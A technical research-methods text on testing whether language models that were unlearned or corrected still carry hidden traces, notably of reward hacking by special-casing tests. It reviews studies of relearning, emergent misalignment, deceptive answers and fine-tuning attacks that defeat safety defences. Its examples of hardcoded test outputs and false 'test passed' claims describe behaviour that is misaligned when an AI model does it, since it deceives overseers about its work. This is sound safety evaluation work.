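The experiment used each optimiser for learning, forgetting and relearning, so it can't show which stage made the difference. It also measured savings against the network's own first attempt and had no never-trained control. Tran and Woo's more recent results also varied with the optimiser. For a language model, Adam or a variant is the natural choice because developers use it. If the savings are small, the experimenter can repeat the comparison with another optimiser.

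### Warm-up and batch size

Many training recipes start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero to its full value over a set number of steps. Suppose a model's progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far. During a linear warm-up of W steps, that sum after t steps is about ηt²/(2W). A model that would need n steps at the full rate then finishes after

t = √(2Wn) steps,

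as long as this is no more than W. If the corrected model needs 40 full-rate steps and the control needs 50, savings are 20%. With a warm-up of 100 steps, they need about 89 and 100, and savings fall to 11%. Gradually lowering the rate later in training does the opposite, because the slower model takes its last steps at lower rates and falls further behind. A constant rate avoids both distortions. If training is unstable without a warm-up, the experimenter can keep it and also report the sum of the learning rates at the point where each model crossed the threshold.

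Batch size determines how many examples each step uses. At 32 examples per batch, 40 steps use 1,280 examples and 50 steps use 1,600. If a batch ten times larger cut the counts to 4 and 5, savings would still be 20%, but a delay of one step in the corrected model would eliminate them. Smaller batches measure savings more finely, but their updates are noisier, so they need more seeds. The batch size during correction may also matter if noisy updates are what degrade representations. Luo and colleagues used the same batch size throughout their grammar experiments, so they did not test this.

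### Full fine-tuning or an adapter

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero, so A has no gradient at the first step and only B changes. A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ therefore changes the model's answers by a different amount in LoRA training than in full fine-tuning, and a rate that works well for one may be too low for the other.

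LoRA's faster recovery in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* may not hold at every learning rate. Each training method needs its own grid of learning rates, and the corrected model and the control must use the same grid. If savings appear with full fine-tuning but not with an adapter, the surviving trace may need changes that a small adapter can't make, or the adapter's learning rate may have been wrong. The grid helps distinguish these explanations.

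### Small changes that overturned published results

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows that small changes to an evaluation can change its conclusion. The paper re-examines two defences, RepNoise and TAR, whose developers had claimed they made models resist retraining for harmful purposes. The original RepNoise evaluation always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating it gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the released model, code and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran the attack with five random seeds. Trying different seeds was enough to make both defences fail in some runs.

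The original tests of TAR mostly used a constant learning rate, in one case after a 30-step warm-up. Qi and colleagues added one with a 100-step warm-up followed by a gradual decay, at the same peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They report that slight changes like this, or even a different implementation of the same training settings, could make the defences much less effective.

The later grid by Rosati and colleagues tests both defences on a newer model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, neither had failed after 510 steps. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the RepNoise model failed after 40 steps and the TAR model after 126, and at 10⁻⁵ they failed after 30 and 66. Results from the lowest rate alone would have supported the original claims.

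Qi and colleagues were interested in attackers, for whom one successful seed is enough. Savings compare typical relearning speeds, so a single fast run of the corrected model is weak evidence when the control might also have had one. The experimenter should train both models on the same set of random data orders and compare them order by order. If the corrected model is faster in all five orders at each of three learning rates, the result is unlikely to depend on a lucky setting. If it is faster in only three of the five orders, and only at 10⁻⁵, a different seed or warm-up could well reverse the result.

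## How the relearning data can create or hide savings

A relearning set tests whether a model kept something from its earlier learning, but it also teaches the behaviour to a model that kept nothing. How much it teaches depends on the number of examples and how much of the behaviour each one reveals.

### Setting the dose

The *dose* is the amount of relearning data a model receives. In the constructed example below, the experimenter trains both models for one pass through a set of hacking demonstrations, then measures how often they special-case tests.

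| Demonstrations | Never-trained control | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% |
| 20 | 4% | 25% |
| 80 | 30% | 55% |
| 320 | 88% | 90% |

Five demonstrations are too few to reveal the trace of the hack left in the corrected model, and 320 teach the hack to the control as well. With 20, the corrected model gains 23 points and the control gains 2, so the demonstrations alone can explain little of the corrected model's gain.

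The experimenter can find this dose with pilot runs on the control alone, training fresh copies on 5, 20, 80 and 320 demonstrations and picking the largest dose that keeps the rate below a preset limit, such as 5%. Min and colleagues kept their backdoor dose small for a similar reason. Including the corrected model in the pilot would tempt the experimenter to choose whichever dose gave the widest gap. As with the learning rate, the experimenter then does new runs of the control at the chosen dose.

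If 20 demonstrations barely change the control, they teach little by themselves, but they may also be too few to reveal a trace of the hack in a corrected model. To check whether they are enough, the experimenter needs a model that almost certainly kept the hack. One way to get such a model is to freeze the lower layers of a copy of the hacking model and then correct it, as Kaleem did with his models of birth cities. If 20 demonstrations don't bring the hack back even in that copy, finding no difference between the corrected model and the control is very weak evidence that the correction removed the hack.

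The useful range of relearning set sizes can be narrow. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) took models that had unlearned a deceptive behaviour and retrained them on exact pairs of prompts and deceptive answers from the unlearning data. After ten pairs, one model gave deceptive answers in 2.2% of held-out cases in one run and 3.3% in another. After 25 pairs, the rate was 88.3%. An experimenter who stopped at ten pairs would have called this model robust. To learn how much of the 88.3% the pairs had taught, an experimenter would need to train a model that had never shown the behaviour on the same 25 pairs.

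*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes that kind of check for forgotten facts. The researchers retrained each unlearned model on a random tenth of the forgotten data and tracked extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from a short opening. Extraction strength stayed low throughout the same retraining in a model originally trained only on the retained data, so the retraining data alone does not explain the rebounds in the unlearned models.

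A report of a dose should give both the number of different examples and the number of passes through them. Twenty demonstrations shown ten times each give a model as many updates as 200 shown once, but much less variety. If each demonstration appears only once and the learning rate is constant, one long run can cover every dose. The checkpoint after 20 demonstrations provides the small-dose comparison, and later checkpoints show how many steps each model needs to pass 50%.

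### A model that had never met the authors

For their experiment with invented authors, Feng and colleagues turned the TOFU benchmark into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions for five passes. At their batch size of 16, that is only about 31, 63 or 156 updates.

Even so, accuracy on held-out questions improved significantly. Names are one plausible source of the regularities that made the answers guessable. In TOFU, Hsiao Yun-Hwa was born in Taipei and Ingrid Christensen in Copenhagen, so a model that learns to match names to places can often guess the birthplace of an author it wasn't trained on.

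Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so its whole gain came from the training questions. An unlearned model could make the same gain, and without this control an experimenter would count it as recovered knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model rises from 30% to 55% and a never-exposed model rises from 30% to 50%. The training questions probably account for 20 of the unlearned model's 25 points, and only the other five could be evidence of a trace.

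If an experimenter drew 500 of the 2,000 questions at random for training, about 94% of the authors would have at least one question in the training set, so the held-out questions would mostly be about people the model had just read about. Splitting the data by author avoids this.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators put as little information as possible into the model they are testing, and disclose an "injection budget" for what they do put in. They illustrate the problem with an attack that used an optimised prompt of 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can carry about

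100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The attack produced correct answers to about 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying those answers, at two bits each, takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. In principle, the prompt could have contained every answer the attack appeared to recover.

A small relearning budget can make a test of facts much more convincing. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model that had unlearned material on biological weapons answered 29.9% of questions correctly. After fine-tuning on five samples from outside the forgotten material, which could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to its original 64.4%.

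A budget helps less with special-casing, because a single demonstration may contain the whole behaviour. By the same calculation, a hacked solution of 60 tokens can carry about 900 bits, and one sentence is enough to describe the trick.

### Format and sentence structure

Relearning data can also hide a trace if their format differs from that of the unlearning data. Feng and colleagues took one model trained to unlearn biological material with multiple-choice questions and another trained to do so with long texts. They retrained copies of both on related, permitted material in each format. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when its format matched the unlearning format. The models were also trained with different unlearning methods, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of format and method.

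*Rethinking Benign Relearning* compared the effects of structure and topic more directly. The researchers made a model trained on TOFU forget ten authors, then checked whether it could still give their full names when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They compared two relearning sets. One had other questions about the forgotten authors, such as their genre or awards. The other had questions about different authors that asked for full names and were phrased the same way as the test questions. Neither set contained the answers to the test questions.

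To measure similarity of structure, they used

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where |s| is the length of a text in characters and d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the other questions about the forgotten authors had 0.23. The table shows how often the models then gave the forgotten names.

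| Relearning steps | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same structure | Retrained model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The retrained model had never seen the forgotten authors and scored 0% after training on either set, so neither set supplied the names. The unlearned model must therefore have kept them. The test covers only about ten names, so each one moves the rate by roughly ten points, but that is too little to explain the gap between 0% and 70%.

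Unlearning seems to have suppressed the standard opening of the answer more than the name. When the researchers supplied the opening ("The full name of the fictitious author ... is"), the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training the model on similar questions about other people restored the opening, and the model then produced the name. When the researchers reworded the questions to be unlearned in many ways before unlearning, the average similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.22, and the names did not return after 50 or more unlearning steps.

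Relearning after correction for reward hacking may be at least as sensitive to structure. In the same study, models trained to refuse the questions or to prefer other answers recovered almost completely within a few steps, faster than models trained by unlearning methods. Training a coding model on honest solutions is arguably closer to teaching a preferred answer than to unlearning. If every corrective example used the same problem layout, the hack might return as soon as the model was trained further on problems in that layout.

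A relearning set for special-casing can't separate structure from content as neatly, though. In TOFU, the experimenter can show the form of the answer and withhold the name, but an example of the form `if n == 12: return 28` already shows the coding model the hack.

### Graded texts and meaningless filler

Earlier work had found that topic mattered most. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark with relearning texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten material. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text described Harry, the next discussed wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was 20 paragraphs of lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. The table gives their results for NPO, scored from 0 to 1 by how much of the original model's answer reappeared.

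| Forgotten material | Before relearning | Most relevant text | Less relevant text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Weapons-related science | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The rise from 0.08 to 0.15 may reflect recovery of hidden knowledge, since filler can't teach a model any biology, but it may also reflect better writing. Unlearning had left this model writing very badly. Its answers had a perplexity of 217, compared with 1.5 for the original model's own answers, where perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the original model. Further training of any kind might have made its writing more normal and so increased the overlap. A never-exposed model with similar damage would show how much of the rise comes from such repair.

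Hu and colleagues left TOFU out of their relearning tests because they found it hard to grade how relevant texts were to invented people. Yet a never-exposed model is easier to make for TOFU than for their other three benchmarks, and their main results don't include one.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that the comparison also failed to control for text length. Each model went through its text once, so longer texts gave more updates. When the researchers trained on every text for the same number of steps and took the highest score from each run, the advantage of relevant text largely disappeared. For Harry Potter, even filler brought back about as much as the description of Harry. Taking the highest score favours noisy runs, but the re-analysis still shows that the same number of passes through sets of different sizes gives different amounts of training.

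The researchers then made a relearning set of trivia about other fictional worlds, with questions such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. This set strongly affected the model's answers about Harry Potter, while a text containing the answers to five of the ten test questions had little effect. After relearning on the trivia, some scores were higher than they had been before unlearning. This suggests that the trivia also taught the model how to answer short questions. A model that had forgotten nothing might have learned the same skill from it. The base model's pretraining data included text about Harry Potter, so this experiment also lacked a never-exposed control.

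### Forgotten, retained and unrelated data

Whether the source of the relearning data appears to matter can depend on how much data is used. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put a six-billion-parameter model through 100 successive unlearning requests, until its accuracy on the forgotten abstracts and computer code fell from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained it on forgotten data, retained data from the same domains, or unrelated data, in amounts from 10% to 100% of the size of the forgotten set.

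| Amount of relearning data | Forgotten data | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

At the smallest dose, only the forgotten data had any real effect, but at the largest dose, all three sources restored most of the accuracy. An experimenter who tested only the largest dose might conclude that the choice of data hardly matters.

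It's uncertain how much of this recovery comes from memory of the forgotten texts. The unlearning had caused what Xu and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on retained data collapses too. Training on unrelated data may have restored a general ability to predict text, which would raise accuracy even on abstracts the model had never seen. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never trained on the forgotten abstracts, so it doesn't show how high accuracy would be without any memory of them.

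In some of Xu and colleagues' other runs, relearning on the forgotten set raised accuracy to 83.8%, above the original 78.9%. They suggest that unlearning had helped the model reorganise what it knew. A simpler possible explanation is that the model had trained again on the texts used to test it.

The same study shows that weak relearning data can make forgetting look permanent. After a more selective unlearning method, accuracy was 37.8%, and relearning on a limited amount of retained data raised it only to 46.9%. In another run, unrelated data raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" matters because these runs used no forgotten data, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forgotten set was enough to restore performance.

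The studies that gave a never-exposed model the same relearning data all used material from a narrow, known dataset. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* included this control in its TOFU experiment, and *Spectral Unlearning* included it for its random tenth. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on the whole set of forgotten TOFU questions and found that a never-exposed model resisted relearning better than any of the unlearned models. Feng and colleagues tested a never-exposed model by itself, and this was enough to reveal the fault in the questions.

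### Three kinds of relearning data for a coding model

The coding model's relearning set could contain demonstrations that name the loophole, demonstrations that only show it, or ordinary tasks in the same format with honest solutions. A demonstration that names the loophole might include the comment "the tests only check 12 and 7, so return the expected values". One that only shows it would contain the same code with no comment. The following results are invented and assume 20 examples of each kind.

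| Relearning data | Never-trained control | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks with the loophole named | 35% | 45% |
| Hacks without comment | 4% | 25% |
| Honest solutions in the same format | 2% | 5% |

When a comment names the loophole, the control can learn what to do on every new problem, so it quickly catches up with the corrected model. The comment could also slow the corrected model if the correction taught it to refuse open requests to cheat. These demonstrations suit a developer who wants to know what would happen if such text entered the training data, but they are a poor way to look for a faint trace of the old behavior. Using less of this data might help, and the experimenter should run a separate pilot for each kind of data.

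Demonstrations without comment are the best choice for the main comparison. They still teach the hack, but the control has to learn from the code that the returned values come from the tests. They also resemble what a model would be trained on if a faulty grader rewarded its hacks.

A rise in hacking after training on honest solutions would be the most telling result, since nothing in the data demonstrates hacking, but it would also be the hardest to measure. On 200 test problems, hacking rates of 5% and 2% are ten hacks and four, a difference that could easily be chance. No rise would mean little, because training on honest solutions to hackable problems is more corrective training. Tasks with the same layout but no visible tests would avoid rewarding honesty in the situation where the model used to cheat.

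The corrected model may also relearn quickly if the demonstrations reuse solutions it wrote before correction, either because it memorized those solutions or because its own style is easy for it to imitate. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* separates these possibilities by retraining on the exact original pairs, on the original prompts with newly sampled deceptive answers, and on questions the model had not seen. For special-casing, the best test of whether the habit survived is to retrain on new problems with hacks written by an unrelated model. A large saving on the original solutions but none on new ones would point to memory of specific code.

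### Identical examples in an identical order

All the models in a comparison need the same examples in the same order, because some examples reveal more than others. Suppose one of 20 demonstrations contains a comment that names the loophole. If that demonstration comes third for the corrected model and eighteenth for the control, a test after ten demonstrations compares a model trained on the comment with one that wasn't. The corrected model would appear to have savings even if it had retained nothing. Shuffling the examples separately for each model would make this error random, but it could still be large with only a few runs. Matching the data orders between models, as in the learning-rate comparisons, avoids the problem.

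Reinforcement learning can't give each model the same data, because each model trains on its own answers, and one that hacks more at the start gets more rewarded hacks to learn from. Fixed demonstrations avoid this problem. If the developer is mainly concerned about reinforcement learning, the experimenter can run that test too, but should report it separately and include the number of rewarded hacks each model produced.

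### Evaluation tasks without a shared template

The problems used to measure special-casing should not share a template with the relearning set. Suppose every relearning problem asks for something like "the sum of the divisors of n", and the evaluation problems have the same wording, function name and test layout. The control may learn to put an `if` statement after that wording without learning to special-case tests anywhere else. Its special-casing rate on the evaluation problems would then rise as fast as the corrected model's, hiding a real saving. The shared template could also create a saving. If correction had mainly suppressed special-casing in that layout, training on the same layout could restore it, and the corrected model would pull ahead of the control on these problems but not on others.

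Feng and colleagues found that the measured recovery of unlearned models after relearning depended on how multiple-choice questions were scored. The models regained their original accuracy when scored by the probability of the correct letter, but did not show the same recovery when scored by the probability of the answer's text, particularly after NPO. Scoring only the letters would have overstated how much knowledge had returned.

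The similarity formula gives a rough check. The lines `if n == 12: return 28` and `if n == 7: return 8` differ by three edits, and the longer one has 21 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 3/21, or 0.86. Hacks resemble one another whatever the problem, and the experimenter can't remove all of that resemblance without removing the behaviour. But the experimenter can change the problem statements, function names, test files and form of the hack. For example, if the demonstrations use `if` statements with whole numbers, the evaluation can include problems about text or lists, where a model would more naturally store the expected answers in a table.

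A second group of evaluation problems that do share the template is still useful. If the corrected model leads the control on both groups, it has probably retained a general tendency to special-case. If it leads only on the problems that share the template, it may have retained little more than a way of answering one kind of prompt.

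## A complete comparison for a corrected reward-hacking model

Researchers have taught models to reward hack and have tried to correct some of them, but as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that retrained a corrected model to hack and compared its relearning speed with a control's. The closest experiments put language models through cycles of good and bad training, and each lacks at least one control that a test of the coding model would need.

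### Faster return after longer exposure

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained open models on incorrect or harmful advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first stage lasted between 128 and 1,024 steps. They started the last stage from the checkpoint whose misalignment rate was closest to the original model's. The longer a model had trained on bad advice at first, the faster its misalignment returned. They found the same pattern when they taught, reversed and retaught safe answers to dangerous requests, and with positive and negative film reviews.

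Huang and colleagues' comparison models differ in the length of the first stage. A model trained for 1,024 steps had more practice at misbehaving than one trained for 128, but it was also more familiar with the topics, format and style of the data. Training another model on good advice for equally long would show how much of the speed-up came from that familiarity. They describe no such control, and no model that skipped the first stage but went through the other two.

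Huang and colleagues used the untrained base model in a separate check. At the matched checkpoints, they measured the average log-probability that each model gave to the tokens in the first-stage data. For safe answers, in one seed, it was −1.376 in the base model, −1.152 after a first stage of 128 steps and −1.041 after 1,024. The last model therefore gave each token, on average, about 1.4 times the probability that the base model did, although the two behaved about equally safely. Huang and colleagues interpret this as an imprint of the earlier training. It may be partly an imprint of style, because a single model, Qwen3-8B, wrote all the safe answers. The trend was less regular for bad advice, where in one seed the value was lower after 1,024 steps (−2.131) than after 128 (−2.080).

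The matching for misalignment was rough because the test had only 44 prompts. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the permitted mismatch of 3 points.

Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why models that behave alike can learn at different speeds. For answers of a single token, and in its simplest form, one training step changes the rate S of a behaviour by about

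ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S)(F_rebound + F_drive),

where η is the learning rate. F_drive is larger when the training data resemble the answers a model gives when it shows the behaviour more than those it gives when it doesn't. Two coding models could both special-case tests in 2% of problems, but the corrected model's few hacks might look much more like the relearning set. It would then have the larger F_drive and relearn faster.

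F_rebound depends on how narrow the model's answers are. If a corrected model nearly always writes the same kind of honest solution, the theory predicts a stronger pull back towards hacking. This is consistent with an experiment on safety training, in which models trained to give one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied safe answers, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. A corrected coding model could therefore return to hacking quickly because its corrective data lacked variety. A sham correction with the same data would give the control the same weakness.

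### Fast realignment and answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on financial advice in three phases. One version trained on risky, safe and then risky advice, and another on safe, risky and then safe advice. The risky and safe datasets contained answers to the same 6,000 questions. In the risky-safe-risky order, misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, apparently because the safe advice had made it resistant.

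Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the corrected model again. They don't establish why length mattered. Longer answers give a model more tokens to learn from per example, and may change how the judging model scores the trained model's replies. Length could also affect the test of the coding model, since an honest solution is often several times as long as a hack.

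The two orders come close to including a sham-corrected control. In the second phase of good-bad-good, the model learns bad advice after training only on good advice, while in the third phase of bad-good-bad, it learns bad advice after training on both. With the original data, the model became misaligned in the first case but not in the second, which is the opposite of savings. However, the model that stayed aligned had been through an extra phase of training, so loss of plasticity could explain the difference. Chance could also explain it, since Rao and colleagues report no repeat runs. They also took 50 answers to each of eight questions, which is much weaker evidence than one answer to each of 400 questions.

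### Five rounds of misalignment and realignment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, alternated misalignment and realignment training for five rounds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used ORPO, a fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each round had five passes through 390 unsafe examples and five through 950 safe ones. After each stage, they measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to 1,900 unsafe questions. As the rounds went on, the model gave fewer unsafe answers after misalignment training and more after realignment. Its general ability declined modestly.

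Zhang and colleagues compared the model only with itself in earlier rounds. A control given the same amount of neutral fine-tuning would show whether the model was becoming harder to change in general, which would explain why both kinds of training lost some of their effect. They also measured the model only at the end of each stage, so their results don't show relearning speed. The model could have become unsafe sooner in the fifth round than in the first and still finished with a lower level of unsafe behavior.

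With LoRA training, 13 unsafe examples were enough to make three of four safety-trained models much less safe. Nobody had misaligned these models before, so the result is useful as a baseline. Huang and colleagues emphasise that a few steps of bad training can bring misalignment back, but without a control, that speed may only show how easily any model learns to misbehave.

Zhang and colleagues also found that most of the misalignment methods failed on Gemma 2. When they applied realignment training to the largely unharmed copies of the model anyway, three of the six realignment methods made them less safe. This training was in effect a sham correction, and it changed the behaviour it was supposed to leave alone, so an experimenter has to measure what a sham correction does.

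### Never-trained controls for useful skills

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) includes the never-trained models that these cycling experiments lack. In its chess experiments, the researchers removed a skill from trained models in several ways, then compared these models with ones that had never trained on the skill. When both started with the same probability of choosing a legal move, the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as the others needed to relearn it. In models of chemical notation, the never-trained models needed 4 to 11 times as many.

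The gap was much smaller for subject–verb agreement in models trained on web text. The never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens, so in some comparisons they learned faster. Special-casing may be more like subject–verb agreement than chess, because its components appear throughout ordinary code.

Another result shows how a head start can exaggerate savings. When the chess models got back only 10% of the skill's training examples, 51 of the 52 models that once had the skill reached the set level, compared with 5 of the 13 never-trained models. But 26 of the 52 were already at that level before the examples returned.

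### Hacking experiments without a relearning stage

Epifano came closest to studying a corrected reward-hacking model. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 hacking demonstrations mixed with an equal number of harmless examples, then compared ways of repairing the training data. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations left the hacking score unchanged. The experiment measured how well the repairs worked but had no relearning stage.

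*It's Just a Small Weapon* doesn't include a relearning stage either, and in Wu and Tang's experiments, hacking returned without any correction in between. They also looked for directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to concepts such as taking a shortcut. These directions were almost the same in the original models, the hacking models and the models trained without the loophole, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99, so comparing them would not reveal which model had learned to hack.

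Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) have released code, data and checkpoints from their reward-hacking experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Another team could use these to run the missing test by adding the correction, the controls and the relearning.

### Four models and two hacks

The full design for the coding model has four arms, and each adds or leaves out one part of the corrected model's history.

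- Arm A learned to special-case tests and was then corrected.
- Arm B is a copy of the parent checkpoint that had only the sham correction.
- Arm C trained in the same coding environment with the loophole closed, then had the sham correction.
- Arm D is the untouched parent.

The experimenter makes separate copies of each model and teaches one the old hack and another a new hack that none of the models has learned. For the new hack, the model could claim in a comment that the code passed a speed test that was never run, and earn a reward if the grader accepts the claim. A pilot on the parent model should confirm that both hacks are about equally hard to learn. Copies learning the same hack get the same demonstrations in the same order, and every copy starts with a fresh optimiser.

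Some changes to the scale of a network's weights leave its outputs the same but alter how fast it trains, so Schulz also put the trained layers of every copy on a common scale before testing the copies.

In this constructed example, the figures are the steps each arm needs to pass a 50% rate of the hack.

| Arm | Old hack | New hack |
|---|---|---|
| A: learned the hack, then corrected | 30 | 60 |
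| B: sham correction only | 90 | 90 |
| C: harmless related training, then sham correction | 60 | 60 |
| D: untouched parent | 45 | 45 |

Three effects produce these numbers. Correction doubles the time needed to learn anything, familiarity with the coding environment cuts that time by a third, and memory of the old hack halves the time needed to relearn it. Starting from the parent's 45 steps:

- B takes 45 × 2 = 90 steps on either hack.
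- C takes 45 × 2 × 2/3 = 60 steps on either hack.
- A takes the same 60 steps on the new hack, which it doesn't remember.
- A takes 60 × 1/2 = 30 steps on the old hack.

Comparing A with C gives the correct saving of one half, because A takes 30 steps and C takes 60. On the new hack, both take 60 steps, so A doesn't learn faster in general. Comparing A with D, which takes 45 steps, gives a saving of one third. This is too low because correction slowed A but not D. Comparing A with B gives a saving of two thirds, which is too high because A knows the coding environment and B doesn't.

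If correction had removed every trace of the hack, A would take 60 steps on the old hack as well. It would then look resistant to hacking compared with D, which takes 45 steps, but would seem to have kept a trace of the hack compared with B, which takes 90. Only the comparison with C would show no difference.

In a real experiment, the three effects are unknown and have to be estimated from the arms. B/D estimates the effect of correction, and C/B estimates the effect of familiarity. Dividing A/C on the old hack by A/C on the new one estimates the effect of memory. The first two estimates assume that the effects multiply. A fifth arm, with harmless training but no sham correction, would test this assumption. If the effects do multiply, this arm should need 45 × 2/3 = 30 steps. Even if it needed 40, the comparison of A with C could still hold, because both have had related training and correction.

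### The model as the unit of replication

Suppose an experimenter trains one model for each arm and then runs the relearning test on each model 20 times with different data orders. If the standard deviation of the step counts is 20% of their mean, the standard error of each model's average is 20%/√20, or about 4.5%. This standard error covers only the uncertainty in measuring that one model. Another model with the same history and a different random seed might have kept more or less of the hack.

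Reinforcement learning makes such differences likely. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict reward hacking, measures its onset by t₅₀, the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers are hacks. It treats t₅₀ as a distribution because repeated runs of the same recipe can start hacking at different times. Models that started hacking at different steps may also differ in what remains after correction.

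If σ_m is the variation between independently trained models, σ_r is the variation between relearning runs, M is the number of models in an arm and r is the number of runs for each, the standard error of the arm's average is

SE = √(σ_m²/M + σ_r²/(Mr)).

With both kinds of variation at 20%, the same 20 relearning runs can give very different precision.

| Independently trained models | Relearning runs for each | Standard error |
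|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 1 | 6.3% |

To reduce the first term in the formula, the experimenter has to repeat the whole training history with new seeds, including the original hacking training and the correction. Extra relearning runs can't reduce it.

### Paired branches and the bootstrap

The arms are easier to compare if the experimenter trains them in matched sets. Each set branches from one parent and uses the same random seed and, wherever the arms share data, the same data order. Whatever makes one set unusually fast or slow then tends to affect all of its arms and partly cancels in the ratios. For each set, the score is

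R = (A_old / C_old) / (A_new / C_new),

which is 0.5 in the worked example.

Schulz tested each pair of copies on four target sequences and averaged the results, so that each pair counted as one observation. When he compared several starting checkpoints, each checkpoint counted as one observation.

Suppose eight sets give R values of 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.38, 0.61, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.45. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.50. The experimenter can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing eight sets at random from these eight, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average. All the relearning runs from a set stay together. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages lies between about 0.44 and 0.57. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few models, and a standard t-interval on the logarithms is a little wider, at 0.42 to 0.59.

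Plantinga and colleagues also bootstrapped over model seeds instead of relearning runs. Resampling three models with replacement gives only ten distinct combinations, so an effect less consistent than theirs would need more models.

A sign-flip test is a useful check with few sets. If history made no difference, each set would be equally likely to have an R above or below 1, and the chance of all eight falling on the same side would be 2/2⁸, or 0.0078. Schulz reported the same p-value when all eight of his pairs favoured the same kind of copy. With five sets the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so reaching the usual 5% level takes at least six.

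The untouched parent, arm D, has no training to repeat. If every set branches from the same parent, arm D is the same model in every set, and the results apply only to that parent. To generalise further, the experimenter needs several parents.

### Decisions to make before the main runs

Before the main runs, the experimenter should fix the main threshold, the relearning dose, the range of learning rates and the number of sets. Deciding how small a saving would matter also helps. Suppose the experimenter decides that values of R between 0.8 and 1.25 are too close to 1 to be important. The result supports the absence of an important trace only if the whole interval for R falls within that range. An interval from 0.6 to 1.5 is inconclusive because it includes both 1 and a saving of 40%.

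Zhou used one set of question templates to measure how much of each fact's answer remained before relearning, and another to score relearning. It is good practice to do the same for the coding model, measuring its starting hacking rate on one set of problems and its relearning on another. If the same problems are used for both, a model that happens to hack unusually little on the first test will probably hack more on the next, and the difference will look like fast relearning.

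### What each pattern of results supports

The table assumes that the experimenter has measured differences precisely enough to distinguish them from chance. "Faster" means fewer steps to the threshold chosen in advance.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| A is faster than C on the old hack, and they are equal on the new one | Something specific to the old hack survived correction |
| A is faster than C on both hacks by the same factor | A learns faster in general, or it kept a general readiness to cheat |
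| A is faster than C on both hacks, but by more on the old one | A specific trace survived, in addition to one of these general effects |
| A is faster than B on the old hack but equal to C | Familiarity with the coding environment explains the apparent saving |
| A and C are equal on both hacks | The test found no trace, though extra suppression in A could hide one |
| A is slower than C on the old hack, and they are equal on the new one | Correction added resistance to the old hack, which may hide a trace |
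| B is slower than D on both hacks | Correction slows learning in general, so D alone is a misleading control |
| C is faster than B on the old hack but not on the new one | The harmless training helped with the old hack in particular and may have taught part of it |
| A is faster than C only at one learning rate or threshold | The result is inconclusive |

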